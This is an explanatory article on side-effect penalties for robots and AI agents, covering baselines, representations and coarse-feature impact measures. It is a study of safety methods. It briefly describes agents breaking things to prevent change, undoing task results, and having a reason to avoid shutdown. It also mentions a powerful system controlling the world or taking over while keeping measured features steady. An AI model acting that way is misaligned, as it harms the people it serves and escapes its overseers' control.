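# State representation and what counts as a side effect for a robot

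## What a side-effect penalty measures

A side effect is a change that a robot or other artificial agent causes in its surroundings and that its task did not call for. Engineers often train such agents by reinforcement learning. A reward function scores each outcome, and the agent learns by trial and error to get a high total score. Anything the designer leaves out of the reward function does not affect the score, so the agent may destroy it for a small gain in score. One proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty that grows with the amount of change the agent has caused. This is called an impact penalty, an impact regularizer or a side-effect penalty. To compute it, the agent needs two descriptions of the world, one of how things are and one of how they would otherwise be. A change that alters neither description adds nothing to the penalty.

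Suppose a household robot has to fetch a mug from the other side of a room, and a vase stands on the shortest path. The reward function has a term for the mug and none for the vase, so the robot knocks the vase over. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) described the same case in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, with a box instead of a mug. A designer who thinks of the vase beforehand can add a negative score for breaking it, but the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and nobody will think of everything. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents a set of small simulated test environments, also says that writing out every constraint by hand is laborious and produces a brittle list. Commercial products have had this problem too. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) describe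 how a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house.

### The formula

Most proposals fit one general form, which Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, use to organize their survey of the field:

reward = task reward − λ · d(state, baseline)

The baseline is the state the robot measures change against, such as the room as it would be if the robot had stayed still. The deviation measure d turns the difference between the actual state and the baseline into a number. The scale λ (lambda), which is zero or more, sets how much that number counts relative to the task reward.

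Suppose the robot earns 10 points for fetching the mug and loses 0.1 points for each step. The route through the vase takes 10 steps and scores 9.0, while the route around it takes 14 steps and scores 8.6. Without a penalty, the robot breaks the vase because that route scores 0.4 points more. Now suppose there is a penalty of λd, where d is the number of objects that differ from the baseline at the end. The mug differs on both routes and the vase only on the short one, so the scores become 9.0 − 2λ and 8.6 − λ. A robot that never moves scores 0. The robot therefore still breaks the vase if λ is below 0.4, goes around the vase to fetch the mug if λ is between 0.4 and 8.6, and stays where it is if λ is above 8.6.

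The same balance is supposed to permit damage that the task requires. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of making an omelette. A ban on all irreversible change would forbid breaking the eggs, but a penalty allows it if the task reward is large enough.

Outside toy examples, λ is hard to choose. Lindner and colleagues say the usual practice is to start with a high value and lower it until the robot behaves as desired. They warn that the useful range can be so narrow that a single step takes the robot from doing nothing to doing damage. In their gridworld experiments, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values between 0.1 and 300 and kept whichever did best on a hidden score that encoded the designer's true preferences. The owner of a kitchen robot has no such score. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable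 Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed λ with one that the system recalibrates as it runs, and derives formal guarantees on how often violations occur. *RLVP* (2026) reports that using a penalty with no task reward drove task success to zero in every training run. Those penalties were for breaking rules, not for changing the state of the world, but side-effect penalties have the same problem because a robot can avoid them by doing nothing.

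The deviation measure usually works on features, where a feature is one quantity in a description of the world, such as a cup's position or whether a door is open. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, write the idea out in general terms: choose N functions that each turn a state into a number, collect the numbers into a list, and take a distance between the actual list and the baseline list, for instance the largest single difference. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025), on agents that learn to control one part of their environment at a time, has a recent working version. It takes a weighted distance from the starting state and sets the weights of the variables that the agent is meant to change to zero. A variable that ranges from 0 to k gets the weight λ/k, so that a quantity in millimetres does not swamp one in metres. This takes care of units and leaves importance alone: a full-range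 change in the position of a newspaper costs as much as a full-range change in the position of a vase. (Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation, two well-known alternatives, compare what the agent could still achieve.)

Changing λ cannot fix a poor deviation measure. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. Some of the possible waste products, such as oxygen, are harmless, and others are toxic. The system picks the reaction that yields the most product for the least waste, even though that waste may be mostly toxic. A high λ keeps the plant idle, but the system may release toxic waste if λ is lowered. The state description includes mass but not toxicity, and even if it included both, somebody would have to decide to penalize a gram of toxic waste more than a gram of oxygen.

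### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the starting state, meaning the world as it was when the robot began. A penalty based on it counts every change since then, whoever caused it, so the robot can reduce its penalty by preventing changes. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, tested such a penalty in a simulated room with a toy train running on a track. The features included the train's location, and the agent immediately broke the train to keep it in one place, even though another feature recorded whether the train was broken. Researchers call this kind of behavior "interference".

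The inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the robot had done nothing since the start. The train would have moved anyway, so the robot isn't penalized for its movement. But this baseline introduces a new problem called offsetting, in which the robot undoes what it has just achieved. In an experiment by Krakovna and colleagues, a vase travels along a conveyor belt and will break at the end, and the agent earns 50 points for lifting it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. With several deviation measures, the agent lifted the vase off, collected its points and put the vase back on the belt.

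A stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would have resulted if the robot had skipped its latest action. The robot is penalized for each action only once, when it takes it, so it has no incentive to offset earlier effects. Every penalty with this baseline worked well in the conveyor-belt test, but the baseline handles delayed effects poorly. If a robot drops a vase from a tall building, then one step later the vase will break whether or not the robot does anything more. The breakage is now part of the baseline, so the penalty misses it. The standard fix is an inaction rollout, which simulates the future from both the actual state and the baseline state, with the robot idle in both, and compares the results.

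*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) shows a flaw in this repair with an example about a door. A robot has to open the front door to go to the shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The rollout predicts this, so the robot receives a penalty when it opens the door. Once the door is open, the broken vase is the default outcome, so closing the door does not reduce the penalty. Closing it would reduce the penalty under the plain inaction baseline. The group had favoured the stepwise version in 2019, but now recommended running the inaction baseline from the start of the episode.

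Lindner and colleagues trace the difficulty to offsetting itself. People want the robot to close the door, which undoes a means to the task, but not to put the vase back on the belt, which undoes the point of the task. None of these baselines can distinguish the two cases. One remedy is to keep rewarding the robot for as long as the task stays done, so that it loses reward if it undoes the task. The survey lists three problems with this: many tasks have no clear finished state, a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the robot ignore harm, and a robot that collects reward for as long as it runs has a reason to avoid being switched off. The remedy looks workable for a mug on a shelf, at least as far as the finished state goes, but much less so for a robot that tidies a house all day.

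Researchers also disagree about what a baseline is for. According to the survey, it should represent a safe policy, and doing nothing is often unsafe. A car whose driver does nothing on a highway will probably crash, and Amodei and colleagues had already pointed out that a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box is not being passive. Krakovna and colleagues hold in their 2020 paper that the baseline represents what happens by default, good or bad, and only filters out events that the agent did not cause. Their version is easier to apply without knowledge of the particular task, but an example from the group's 2019 paper shows a drawback. On a winding road, where a crash is the default at every moment, the stepwise baseline does not penalize a driving agent for spilling coffee in the car.

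### What the robot has in place of the state

The formula contains the word "state", and a robot in a kitchen never has the state. The state is the full condition of the world at one moment, whether or not the robot can sense it. An observation is what the robot's sensors report at that moment, such as a camera image or a set of joint angles. A representation is the description of the world, computed from observations, on which the robot calculates the penalty. For a shut freezer the state includes the temperature of the peas, the observation is a picture of a white door, and the representation may be no more than "freezer: closed". What the robot can really compute is therefore

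reward = task reward − λ · d(representation of the world as it is, representation of the baseline)

The robot has to predict the baseline, because no sensor can observe a kitchen in which the robot did nothing. In 2019 Krakovna and colleagues gave their agents a perfect model of the environment for this purpose. A real robot's predictions will contain errors, and each error looks like a change the robot caused.

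In gridworlds, which are simulated boards of a few dozen squares, the simulator gives the agent the whole state, so state, observation and representation are the same. Gridworld experiments provide good evidence about interference and offsetting, but little about what happens when the representation leaves something out.

With a bad description of the state, a penalty can miss a harmful change by scoring it the same as no change, or over-penalize a harmless one by giving it a high score. Amodei and colleagues noticed early that the penalty depends on the representation, and gave the example of a spinning fan. The fan is constantly changing if the representation records the angle of its blades, but unchanging if it records only that the fan is on.

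Saisubramanian and colleagues also distinguish observing a side effect, which depends on the agent's sensors and representation, from recognizing it as undesirable. A robot may detect the scratch it has left on a wall but have no information that anyone minds scratches. A side-effect penalty works without this information by penalizing every change the robot detects, so it penalizes harmless changes too.

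### Side effects, harm and the frame problem

When the robot puts the mug on the shelf, the mug's new position is a task effect, because the task called for that change. Every other change the robot causes is a side effect, which may be harmful, neutral or good. (Saisubramanian and colleagues use "negative side effects" for the undesired ones.) A harm is a change for the worse for somebody, whatever its cause, so if the wind knocks over a vase, that may be a harm but it is not the robot's side effect. A side-effect penalty can also discourage good side effects. In one test by Shah and colleagues, a toy train would stop unless someone put a new battery in it. The two penalties they compared penalized replacing the battery like any other change, and when the task reward did not include the train, the train stopped.

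The argument for penalizing all side effects is that they are bad on average. People have arranged their homes to suit themselves, so a random disturbance is more likely to spoil something than to improve it. Amodei and colleagues made this argument in 2016, and it is plausible for a kitchen. Because it is about averages, it can't be used to judge whether a particular change is bad.

Writers on side effects often link them to the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes raised in 1969 for programs that use logic to reason about actions. To predict the result of picking up a mug, such a program has to derive that the mug is now in the hand, and also that the vase is still standing, the door is still open and the wall is still white. Unless there is a shorter way to express these non-effects, the programmer has to state them for each action. Krakovna and colleagues see the same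 challenge in both problems, since predicting an action's results means considering everything it leaves alone, and avoiding side effects means considering everything it ought to leave alone.

Lindner and colleagues split the ideal reward function into a part for the task and a part for the environment. Designers find the task part fairly easy to specify because they built the robot for that task and have thought about it. The environment part has to cover everything else. A side-effect penalty is a rough substitute for the environment part. It penalizes changes from the baseline, so the robot should make one only when the task reward outweighs the penalty. This saves the designer from listing everything the robot should leave alone, but the penalty protects only things that are included in the representation.

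### A test scene

This invented kitchen scene is for comparing two kinds of description. A robot carries a mug from the counter to a shelf. By the time the mug is in place, six other things have changed.

| | Change | Cause | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A cloud darkens the room | Weather | No |
| B | A cereal box slides 30 cm along the counter | Robot | No |
| C | A vase cracks but stays in place | Robot | Yes |
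| D | The freezer plug comes 2 cm out of its socket and loses contact | Robot | Yes: the food will thaw |
| E | The owner's keys end up 120 cm away in a closed drawer | Robot | Yes: the owner cannot find them |
| F | The gripper carries raw chicken juice to a chopping board and leaves no visible trace | Robot | Yes: someone may fall ill |

The distance an object moves does not indicate how much harm was done. The cereal box moves fifteen times as far as the plug and nobody minds, while the vase does not move at all. Two of the harms are also partly in the future, because when the robot lets go of the mug, the food is still frozen and nobody has yet used the board. All six changes are part of the state, including the bacteria on the board, whether or not a camera can see them. Someone who knew the full state and the owner's wishes would penalize the robot for each of C, D, E and F, but not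 for A or B.

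## Why pixel and joint-angle distances are not enough

A designer can save effort by using sensor readings as the representation. Camera images and joint angles are already lists of numbers, so the robot can subtract the baseline list from the current one without anyone having to define a vase or a freezer. The penalty for each change then depends on the layout of the sensors and the units of measurement, so the method is not neutral, even though it doesn't single out any object.

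### Camera images

A 128-by-128 greyscale image of the test kitchen has 16,384 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The cloud (change A) darkens every pixel by 0.05, and the crack in the vase (C) changes 40 pixels by 0.3 each. One common deviation measure, the sum of the absolute differences, is 819 for the cloud and 12 for the crack. Another, the Euclidean distance, is the square root of the sum of the squared differences, which is 6.4 for the cloud and 1.9 for the crack. The harmless cloud scores 68 times as high as the harmful crack by the sum and more than three times as high by the Euclidean distance.

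The table adds invented figures for the other changes.

| Change | Pixels changed | Change in each | Sum | Euclidean distance | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: cloud | 16,384 | 0.05 | 819 | 6.4 | 0.05 |
| B: cereal box slides | 1,000 | 0.4 | 400 | 12.6 | 0.4 |
| C: vase cracks | 40 | 0.3 | 12 | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| D: plug comes out | 10 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| E: keys go into drawer | 20 | 0.4 | 8 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
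| F: juice on board | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both harmless changes score higher than all four harmful ones on the sum and on the Euclidean distance. The largest single difference, which Naiff and Goel mention as an option, scores the crack higher than the cloud. But it still scores the cereal box the same as the keys and higher than the other harms, and it gives a whole shelf of cracked vases the same 0.3 as one cracked vase.

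If the baseline is the starting state, these scores can also cause interference. The robot could switch on a lamp to restore the brightness, which would remove most of the 819 points. It would do this even if it had to crack a vase on the way to the switch, because the crack adds only 12 points.

An inaction baseline should solve this if the robot can predict the baseline image very accurately, since the cloud would have darkened the room anyway. An average error of 0.0007 per pixel adds up to 12 over the whole image, as much as the crack. That per-pixel error is less than a fifth of the smallest brightness step that an ordinary eight-bit camera records, so sensor noise alone can exceed it.

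A robot's camera is often on its head or arm, so it moves when the robot works. An image from a new angle differs from the old one in nearly every pixel, even if nothing in the room has changed. If the average difference per pixel is 0.1, the sum is 1,638, twice the score of the cloud. Most of the penalty then depends on where the camera is pointing. The score also depends on distance. From twice as far away, the crack covers about 10 pixels and scores 3. A fixed camera on the ceiling removes the effect of camera movement, but the penalty still weights each object by how many pixels it fills.

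### Joint angles and units

Joint angles describe only the robot's body. If the arm returns to its resting pose after putting the mug on the shelf, the distance from the starting angles is zero, whatever the arm did in between. All six changes in the test scene then score zero.

A designer might therefore combine joint angles with measured positions of objects, but angles and positions come in different units. Suppose a joint has turned by 0.5 radians and the cereal box has slid 0.30 metres. The joint has changed more in radians and metres (0.5 against 0.30), but the box has changed more in degrees and centimetres (30 against 28.6). In radians and millimetres, the box's change is 600 times the joint's. A robot choosing between turning the joint and pushing the box could choose differently depending on the units, even though the physical changes are the same.

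Lindner and colleagues point out that the scale λ generally has to convert units between the penalty and the task reward. But λ multiplies the whole penalty, so it can't change how radians are weighted against metres, and each variable needs its own weight.

Two variables may not be comparable even if they share a unit. If an arm is 0.8 metres long, a turn of 0.5 radians at the shoulder swings the hand through 40 centimetres. The same turn at the wrist moves the fingertips about 5 centimetres if the hand is 10 centimetres long. The joint-angle distance is the same for both turns, although the shoulder turn is much more likely to sweep a vase off the counter.

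### Dividing by the range

The usual fix is to divide each change by the range of its variable, which gives the same result in any units. If a joint turns 0.5 radians out of a possible 5, and a box slides 0.3 metres along a 3-metre counter, each has changed by a tenth of its range. *Focused Skill Discovery* uses this method, and its experiments show what it can do when the variables are well chosen.

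The agents in that work learn "skills", short routines for later use in longer tasks. Each skill has one target variable that it is supposed to change. The paper defines side effects as the expected number of other variables that differ between the start and end of the skill. Training rewards a skill for controlling its target and penalizes it for changing anything else. The paper applies this scheme to three existing skill-learning methods in three gridworlds, with 16 skills for each method. In one gridworld, the agent collects tools from four rooms. In ForageWorld, it collects resources and can trample three plants, which never grow back. In MudWorld, it has to cross mud to reach a treasure and then leaves mud on clean squares.

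In the four rooms, agents with these focused skills explored 5.3, 2.7 and 3.0 times as efficiently as agents with the ordinary versions, as measured by the share of states they could reach with a given number of skills. In the tests for side effects, agents trained on a reward that ignored damage. For example, they earned one point for collecting the resources and reaching the far corner, however many plants they had destroyed. Across 50 training runs for each kind of agent, only those with focused skills did well on the true task, which required them to leave the plants alone. Without the penalty (λ = 0), focused skills failed in MudWorld. Raising λ generally helped, though performance fell slightly when λ was too high.

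An earlier method, DUSDi, instead penalizes any statistical link between the choice of skill and the non-target variables. The paper's example of the weakness in this approach is a robot arm and a cup of coffee. If every skill knocks the cup over, the state of the cup does not depend on which skill the robot chose, so DUSDi applies no penalty. A penalty on distance from the starting state does count the spill. When the paper compared the two penalties in experiments, DUSDi skills collected the resources but damaged nearby plants. This is good evidence for penalizing change directly, provided that the variables include the side effect, such as the spill.

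The ForageWorld result is weaker evidence that dividing by the range produces the right weights. The method relies on variables defined in advance, and in ForageWorld these are the agent's position, two resource counts and the condition of each plant. The designers had already left out everything irrelevant and included plant damage. Even so, destroying a plant and finishing at the opposite end of the grid receive the same penalty when neither is the target, because both are full-range changes. The agent therefore learned to return to its starting position when collecting objects. This does no harm in a gridworld, but ending up in a different square is not as bad as killing a plant.

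Ranges also depend on things that have nothing to do with harm. If the counter is 1.5 metres long instead of 3, sliding the cereal box the same distance counts twice as much. The freezer plug moves 2 centimetres, which is less than one hundredth of the range if its position can vary by 3 metres. If the variable records only whether the plug makes contact, the same event is a full-range change, about 150 times as large. This difference comes from the choice of variable. Every pixel in the camera image already ranges from 0 to 1, so dividing by the range leaves the cloud at 819 and the crack at 12.

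### The ugly duckling theorem

A designer cannot avoid choosing weights by including every possible feature and counting them all equally. Satosi Watanabe's ugly duckling theorem, from 1969, shows that if all predicates count equally, a duckling resembles a swan exactly as much as one swan resembles another. A predicate here is anything that can be true or false of a thing, such as "is white" or "is white or weighs over a kilo".

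A penalty that counts the predicates on which two states differ can be the same for a moved cereal box as for a cracked vase. With three possible kitchens, one untouched, one with a moved box and one with a cracked vase, there are eight possible predicates, each true of a different subset of the three, including all and none. The untouched kitchen shares two true predicates with the moved-box kitchen: "the vase is whole" and the trivial predicate that is true of all three. It also shares two with the cracked-vase kitchen, "the box is in its usual place" and the trivial one. The two changed kitchens share "something has changed" and the trivial one. Each pair differs on four of the eight predicates, so the penalty is 4 for moving the box and 4 for cracking the vase.

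The count works for any number n of fully described possibilities, which have 2ⁿ predicates. For any two possibilities, 2ⁿ⁻² predicates are true of both, and another 2ⁿ⁻² are true of each one alone. So of the predicates true of at least one, a third are always true of both. If we add a burned-down kitchen as a fourth possibility, it and the kitchen with the moved box each differ from the untouched kitchen on eight of the sixteen predicates.

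*Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* (Blumson, 2022) separates the argument into three premises: any two different things share the same number of predicates as any other two, every possible predicate corresponds to a property, and resemblance depends only on how many properties two things share and how many they do not. Together these imply that any two different things are equally alike, which is absurd, so at least one premise must be false. The argument works even with finitely many predicates, which is the case for a robot because its sensors can produce only finitely many readings.

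Some philosophers reject the premise about properties and count only a limited set as genuine. Blumson shows that several natural ways to limit the set fail. If only predicates true of something that exists count as properties, the shared fraction is still one third. If only complete descriptions count, no two different things share any properties, so every resemblance between them is zero. David Armstrong accepts "red and square" as a property when something is both, but rejects properties formed with "or". Yet "red" is logically equivalent to "red, or red and square". He can keep both "red" and "square" only by treating them as the same property. Each thing then has only one property, and all resemblances between different things are again zero.

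Blumson responds by changing the last premise and giving properties different weights. He adds that using a limited set of properties is the special case in which every weight is one or zero. A robot's feature list is an example of this special case. The pixel distance gives a weight of one to each of 16,384 brightness values and zero to "the vase is whole".

The theorem does not show which weights are right. According to Blumson, some philosophers, such as Nelson Goodman, think weights depend on what people find important, while others, such as David Lewis, hold that some properties are objectively more natural than others. Lewis's clearest examples are physical properties such as mass and charge, in which ordinary objects seldom resemble each other. Even if Lewis is right, his view would not help a kitchen robot much, because whether a crack in a vase matters depends on what the owner wants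 from the vase. Arbital's *Low impact*, an encyclopedia-style article on AI systems that try to have little impact, likewise says that the choice of which variables to protect depends on values.

Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, groups the ugly duckling theorem with Goodman's "grue", an invented colour word. In one common version, before a certain date a thing is grue if it is green at the time, and after that date it is grue if it is blue at the time. An emerald that stays green stops being grue after the date, so whether it has changed depends on the words used to describe it. A robot's features are its vocabulary, and logic alone gives no reason to prefer one set of features over another.

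### States that share a description

Once a designer has chosen features and weights, the robot computes a representation φ(s) of each world state s, and its penalty is λ · d(φ(s), φ(baseline)). If φ(s₁) = φ(s₂), the two states get the same penalty against a given baseline, whatever λ and d are. When s₁ contains a harm and s₂ does not, a penalty high enough to prevent s₁ also penalizes the harmless s₂, and one low enough to allow s₂ also allows the harm.

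A simple way for the robot to reduce noise is to shrink its kitchen image to 8 by 8 pixels by averaging blocks of 16 by 16. If the crack in the vase darkens 40 of the 256 pixels in one block by 0.3, the block's average falls by about 0.047. With the vase undamaged, the mug might instead cast a faint shadow from its new place on the shelf and darken all 256 pixels by 0.047. The two small images are identical, so the robot has to treat the crack and the shadow alike.

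This is a stronger result than the one about the cloud. The cloud and the crack have different descriptions, and changing the formula to the largest difference reversed their order. In the small image, the crack and the shadow have the same description, so no formula can separate them. Similarly, in the chemical plant example from the survey by Lindner and colleagues, ten kilograms of waste oxygen and ten kilograms of poison have the same description if it records only mass. And when two states produce the same sensor readings, processing the readings cannot separate them.

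A designer can still compromise by penalizing every darkening by the average harm. If one darkening in ten is a crack, the rest are harmless shadows, and the owner rates the harm of a crack at 50 points, the penalty is 5 points per darkening. This is right on average, but it is a tenth of the right penalty for a crack and 5 points too high for a shadow. Whether these errors are tolerable depends on how often harmful and harmless states have the same description, which a researcher can estimate from labelled examples.

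Different states can sometimes share a description without harming the agent's behavior. The MudWorld agent knows how many squares are muddy but not which ones, so many layouts look the same to it. *Focused Skill Discovery* points out that the agent can still behave optimally, because it should always leave as little mud as possible. This works only because mud is equally bad on every square. In a house with a tiled hall and a white carpet, the count would not be enough, because mud is worse on the carpet.

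### Whether a finer description helps

A finer description can separate harmful states from harmless ones, but every added detail also creates differences that nobody cares about. The full image separates the crack from the shadow, and a description that included everything in the state would never treat a harmful state and a harmless one as the same. *The mathematics of reduced impact*, a forum post on how to measure the impact of an AI system, warns that a measure may group worlds that people would find very different, or separate worlds that they would consider virtually identical. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Safe impact measure*, similarly requires the measure to cover every variable a human might care about, without so many false alarms that no plan counts as low-impact.

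Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) point out in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* that everything an AI system does or fails to do has some effect on all possible futures. Particles end up in different places, and the differences grow with time. If the state description includes every particle, almost any action leads to a world that differs from the baseline almost everywhere. A penalty for differing from the baseline is then what Arbital calls "maxed out": every action gets the same penalty, so it no longer affects which one the system chooses.

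In the mug example from the previous section, the route through the vase scored 9.0 and the route around it 8.6. If any movement causes the same maximum deviation D, these scores become 9.0 − λD and 8.6 − λD, while a robot that stays still and matches the baseline scores 0. The robot breaks the vase if λD is below 9.0 and does nothing if it is above, so no value of λ makes it go around. Lindner and colleagues describe the same choice between doing nothing and causing damage in environments that are highly sensitive to ordinary actions.

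Armstrong and Levinstein therefore propose to make the description coarse on purpose, in a section with the title "Twenty billion questions". Choose a huge number of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness at the South Pole and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds with the same values for all of these belong to the same cell and count as equivalent. Let X mean that the AI system has been switched on and ¬X that it has not, and let V be a complete list of values. The penalty is

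R = the maximum, over all V, of |P(V given X) − P(V given ¬X)|

where P is the probability that the world ends up in the cell with the values V. The quantities must not be too closely tied to X. The AI system's own electricity use is unsuitable, for instance, but the use of the whole county will do if the system's share disappears in the noise. The hope is that a system cannot gain great power without disturbing at least some of the billions of quantities. Nobody has to measure them precisely, since their job is only to define the cells.

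Using probabilities also handles some accidental effects. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI system that makes breakfast for a voter on the day of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits, votes differently as a result, and changes the winner. Nobody could have predicted this, so each candidate's chance of winning, as estimated beforehand, is about the same with or without the breakfast, and the effect adds little to R. They argue this is correct, because many minor events could have swung such an election.

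Adding detail to the state description can shrink the formula's penalty even when the danger is unchanged. Suppose the description covers only the condition of the vase, and the chance of a crack is 0.20 with the robot on and 0.01 with it off. Then R is 0.19. Now add weather readings with 1,000 equally likely combinations, which the robot does not affect. Each cell now contains a thousandth of the old probability, so R falls to 0.00019, although the vase is in just as much danger. Adding up the differences over all cells avoids this, since the total stays at 0.38. Armstrong and Levinstein offer the maximum only as one measure that could work and mention softer versions.

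The proposal also accepts that some different states will have the same description. It is meant for a powerful AI system that might transform the world. A household robot could smash every plate in the kitchen without changing a measurement such as the air pressure in Dhaka, so someone has to add the plates to the description to protect them. The description can also miss very large changes. *The mathematics of reduced impact* concedes that an AI system could in theory take over the cosmos while keeping the chosen measurements, such as each country's GDP, nearly unchanged.

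Lindner and colleagues give two reasons why coarse features may not prevent paralysis. First, the environment remains just as sensitive, so small disturbances can grow until they change the coarse features too, as when a slight movement of air eventually changes the weather. Second, an advanced AI system might change its own features to predict better, and its designers would then no longer control how fine those features are. Arbital describes how testing could miss this. At first, the system has a simple model of cause and effect in which most of its actions leave most things unchanged, and it behaves well. Later it acquires a more detailed model in which every action affects everything, and the penalty no longer affects its choices.

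The objection about chaos is strongest when the system compares one predicted future with another. R compares probabilities instead, and the order of the calculation matters. *The mathematics of reduced impact* gives the example of an AI system that predicts its actions will move a hurricane but cannot predict where. If it estimates the chance of a hurricane in each place with and without its actions, then compares the two estimates, they are nearly equal everywhere and the penalty is small. If it estimates the difference between the two futures directly, that difference is large. Lindner and colleagues also favour comparing probabilities, but wrote in 2021 that they knew of no concrete method that did so.

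Arbital raises the concern that if only foreseeable effects count, a system could release poisons as long as it did not know who would be hurt. A well-chosen coarse feature partly addresses this. Nobody can predict which person will fall ill, but the expected number of sick people rises, and a penalty on that number counts the increase. In the case of the chicken juice on the chopping board, the robot can likewise predict that somebody will probably use the board next without knowing who.

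A penalty on coarse features may also give a powerful system a reason to control the world. One comment on *The mathematics of reduced impact* predicts that the system would deploy nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel out its own butterfly effects and keep the coarse measurements on their original trajectory. The commenter adds that giving the measurements different weights would not fix this. In a similar example from Arbital, a system sets up weather control so that its later actions no longer disturb the weather.

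Chaos is less of a problem for a kitchen robot over the few minutes it takes to shelve a mug. The robot's movements disturb the air throughout the room, but whether the vase is whole and the plug is in its socket depends mostly on where its arm goes. Features that describe the vase and the plug can record this damage while leaving out the air and the exact brightness of the wall, as long as the designer thought to include them.

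## Counting the objects that have moved

An object-centric representation lists the objects in a scene with the position and orientation of each, which roboticists together call the object's pose. The position is three numbers, such as the object's distances in metres along the length, width and height of the room. The orientation is three angles that describe how the object is turned. For a kitchen with 40 loose objects, the list has 240 numbers, compared with 16,384 in the small greyscale image of the test kitchen. None of the 240 numbers change when a cloud darkens the room.

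The simplest penalty on such a list adds up how far each object, except the one the task is about, has moved from its baseline position. Every term is in metres, so units are a problem only if the designer also wants to count rotation. The problem of weights remains, because a plain sum counts a metre of movement the same for every object.

### Where the list comes from

A physics simulator has to keep the pose of every object to work out what happens next, so a program can read the poses from its records. The positions are exact, but the records contain only what the simulator models. Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026) point out in *OopsieVerse* that most robot simulators do not model damage, so a glass that the robot has slammed into a shelf stays intact in the records. Whoever built the scene also decided what counts as an object. A freezer's plug may have its own entry, be part of the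 freezer, or be missing.

A real robot has to estimate the list from its sensors. Wada, James and Davison (2022), in *SafePicking*, describe a robot arm that does this with a colour and depth camera on its wrist. One neural network finds the objects in each image and identifies their types. The system merges the depth readings from several viewpoints into a three-dimensional grid, and another network uses the grid to estimate each object's pose. The system then places a complete 3D model of the object at that pose, including the side the camera cannot see. This requires a 3D model of every object beforehand, which is reasonable for a warehouse but less so for a home kitchen.

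The system ignores any detection with a confidence below 75%. Wada and colleagues accept that it will sometimes overlook an object for this reason, and rely on another viewpoint to find it. If a penalty used this list, the robot could knock over an overlooked object without being penalised. Errors in position can add a penalty when nothing has moved. If the estimates for 40 objects each shift by 2 mm between two measurements, the sum is 8 cm. If the system mixes up two identical glasses at opposite ends of the counter, both seem to have moved its whole length.

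Agboh and Dogar (2021) avoided most of these errors in *Robust Physics-Based Manipulation by Interleaving Open and Closed-Loop Execution* by tracking the objects on a shelf with a motion-capture system, which is suitable for a laboratory.

Some neural networks find objects without labels or 3D models. They compress an image into a fixed number of vectors, called slots, and rebuild the image from them. During training, each slot tends to represent one region of the image, and in simple scenes these regions are often objects. In cluttered scenes, a slot may cover two touching objects, half an object, or a patch of wall. The slots can also come out in a different order for the next image, so a program has to match them before comparing them. Even then, the difference between two slots doesn't measure distance in the room, because the slots contain learned numbers.

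Because of these difficulties, researchers usually compute displacement penalties in simulation. Wada and colleagues trained their robot in a simulator because they found it hard to track real objects well enough to calculate the reward, though the real robot still used estimated poses to decide how to move. The robot had to pull one object out of a pile, and its penalty was the total movement of all the others. In 600 new simulated piles, the other objects moved about 20% less than when the robot lifted the object straight up. Adding errors to the estimated poses made almost no difference as long as the robot also had the raw depth readings.

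For the real-world test, the group had to use another measure. The robot scanned the height of the pile's surface before and after, and a program compared the two scans, excluding the target's region. Over 20 piles, the changed volume averaged 2.1 litres for the full system and 3.2 litres for a version without object poses. For a pile of groceries, changed volume is a reasonable substitute for a count of moved objects, but it doesn't show which object moved.

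### A penalty on displacement

*Towards Disturbance-Free Visual Mobile Manipulation* (Ni, Ehsani and colleagues, 2021) reports an early full test of a displacement penalty. A simulated robot has 200 steps to drive through a kitchen, pick up an object such as a mug or an egg, and carry it to a given place. The best earlier agent managed this in 62% of episodes, but in only about 30% without moving anything else.

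Let dₜ be the sum, at step t, of the distances of all objects except the target from where they started. The new reward at each step is

r′ₜ = rₜ + λ(dₜ₋₁ − dₜ)

where rₜ is the original reward. The agent pays when the total displacement grows and gets a refund when it shrinks. Suppose the agent pushes a chair, so that d goes from 0 to 0.2 and then 0.5 metres, and then pushes it most of the way back, to 0.1. The three differences are −0.2, −0.3 and +0.4, which add up to −0.1. The steps in between cancel, and mathematicians say that such a sum telescopes. Over a whole episode only the final displacement remains, and the penalty is λ times d at the last step.

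This is exact only if later rewards count as much as earlier ones. Ni and colleagues discounted rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, as is usual in reinforcement learning, and set λ to 15 points per metre. The agent then loses 13.6 points for moving a chair one metre at step 10 and regains only 8.2 for moving it back at step 60, a net loss of 5.4 points even though the chair ends up where it began. Discounting also reduces the penalty for late damage, so the agent loses only 3.3 points for the same push at step 150.

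The baseline is the starting state, which can lead to interference, as with the toy train. That problem doesn't arise in these simulated kitchens because nothing in them moves on its own, but it would in a home with children. The robot could reduce its penalty there by taking a toy from a child and putting it back where it started.

Ni and colleagues considered penalizing collisions instead, but gave several reasons for preferring displacement. Comparing positions in a simulator takes less computation than measuring contact forces. The agent has only a depth camera, and it can hardly learn to avoid events it cannot see. Penalizing displacement also lets the agent move a chair out of the way if it puts the chair back. Bumping into a wall brings no penalty, because the wall doesn't move.

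### Why agents gave up

An episode counted as free of disturbance if the final sum was below about 0.01 metres. The table gives averages over five training runs. The agents were tested in kitchens and with types of object that did not appear in training.

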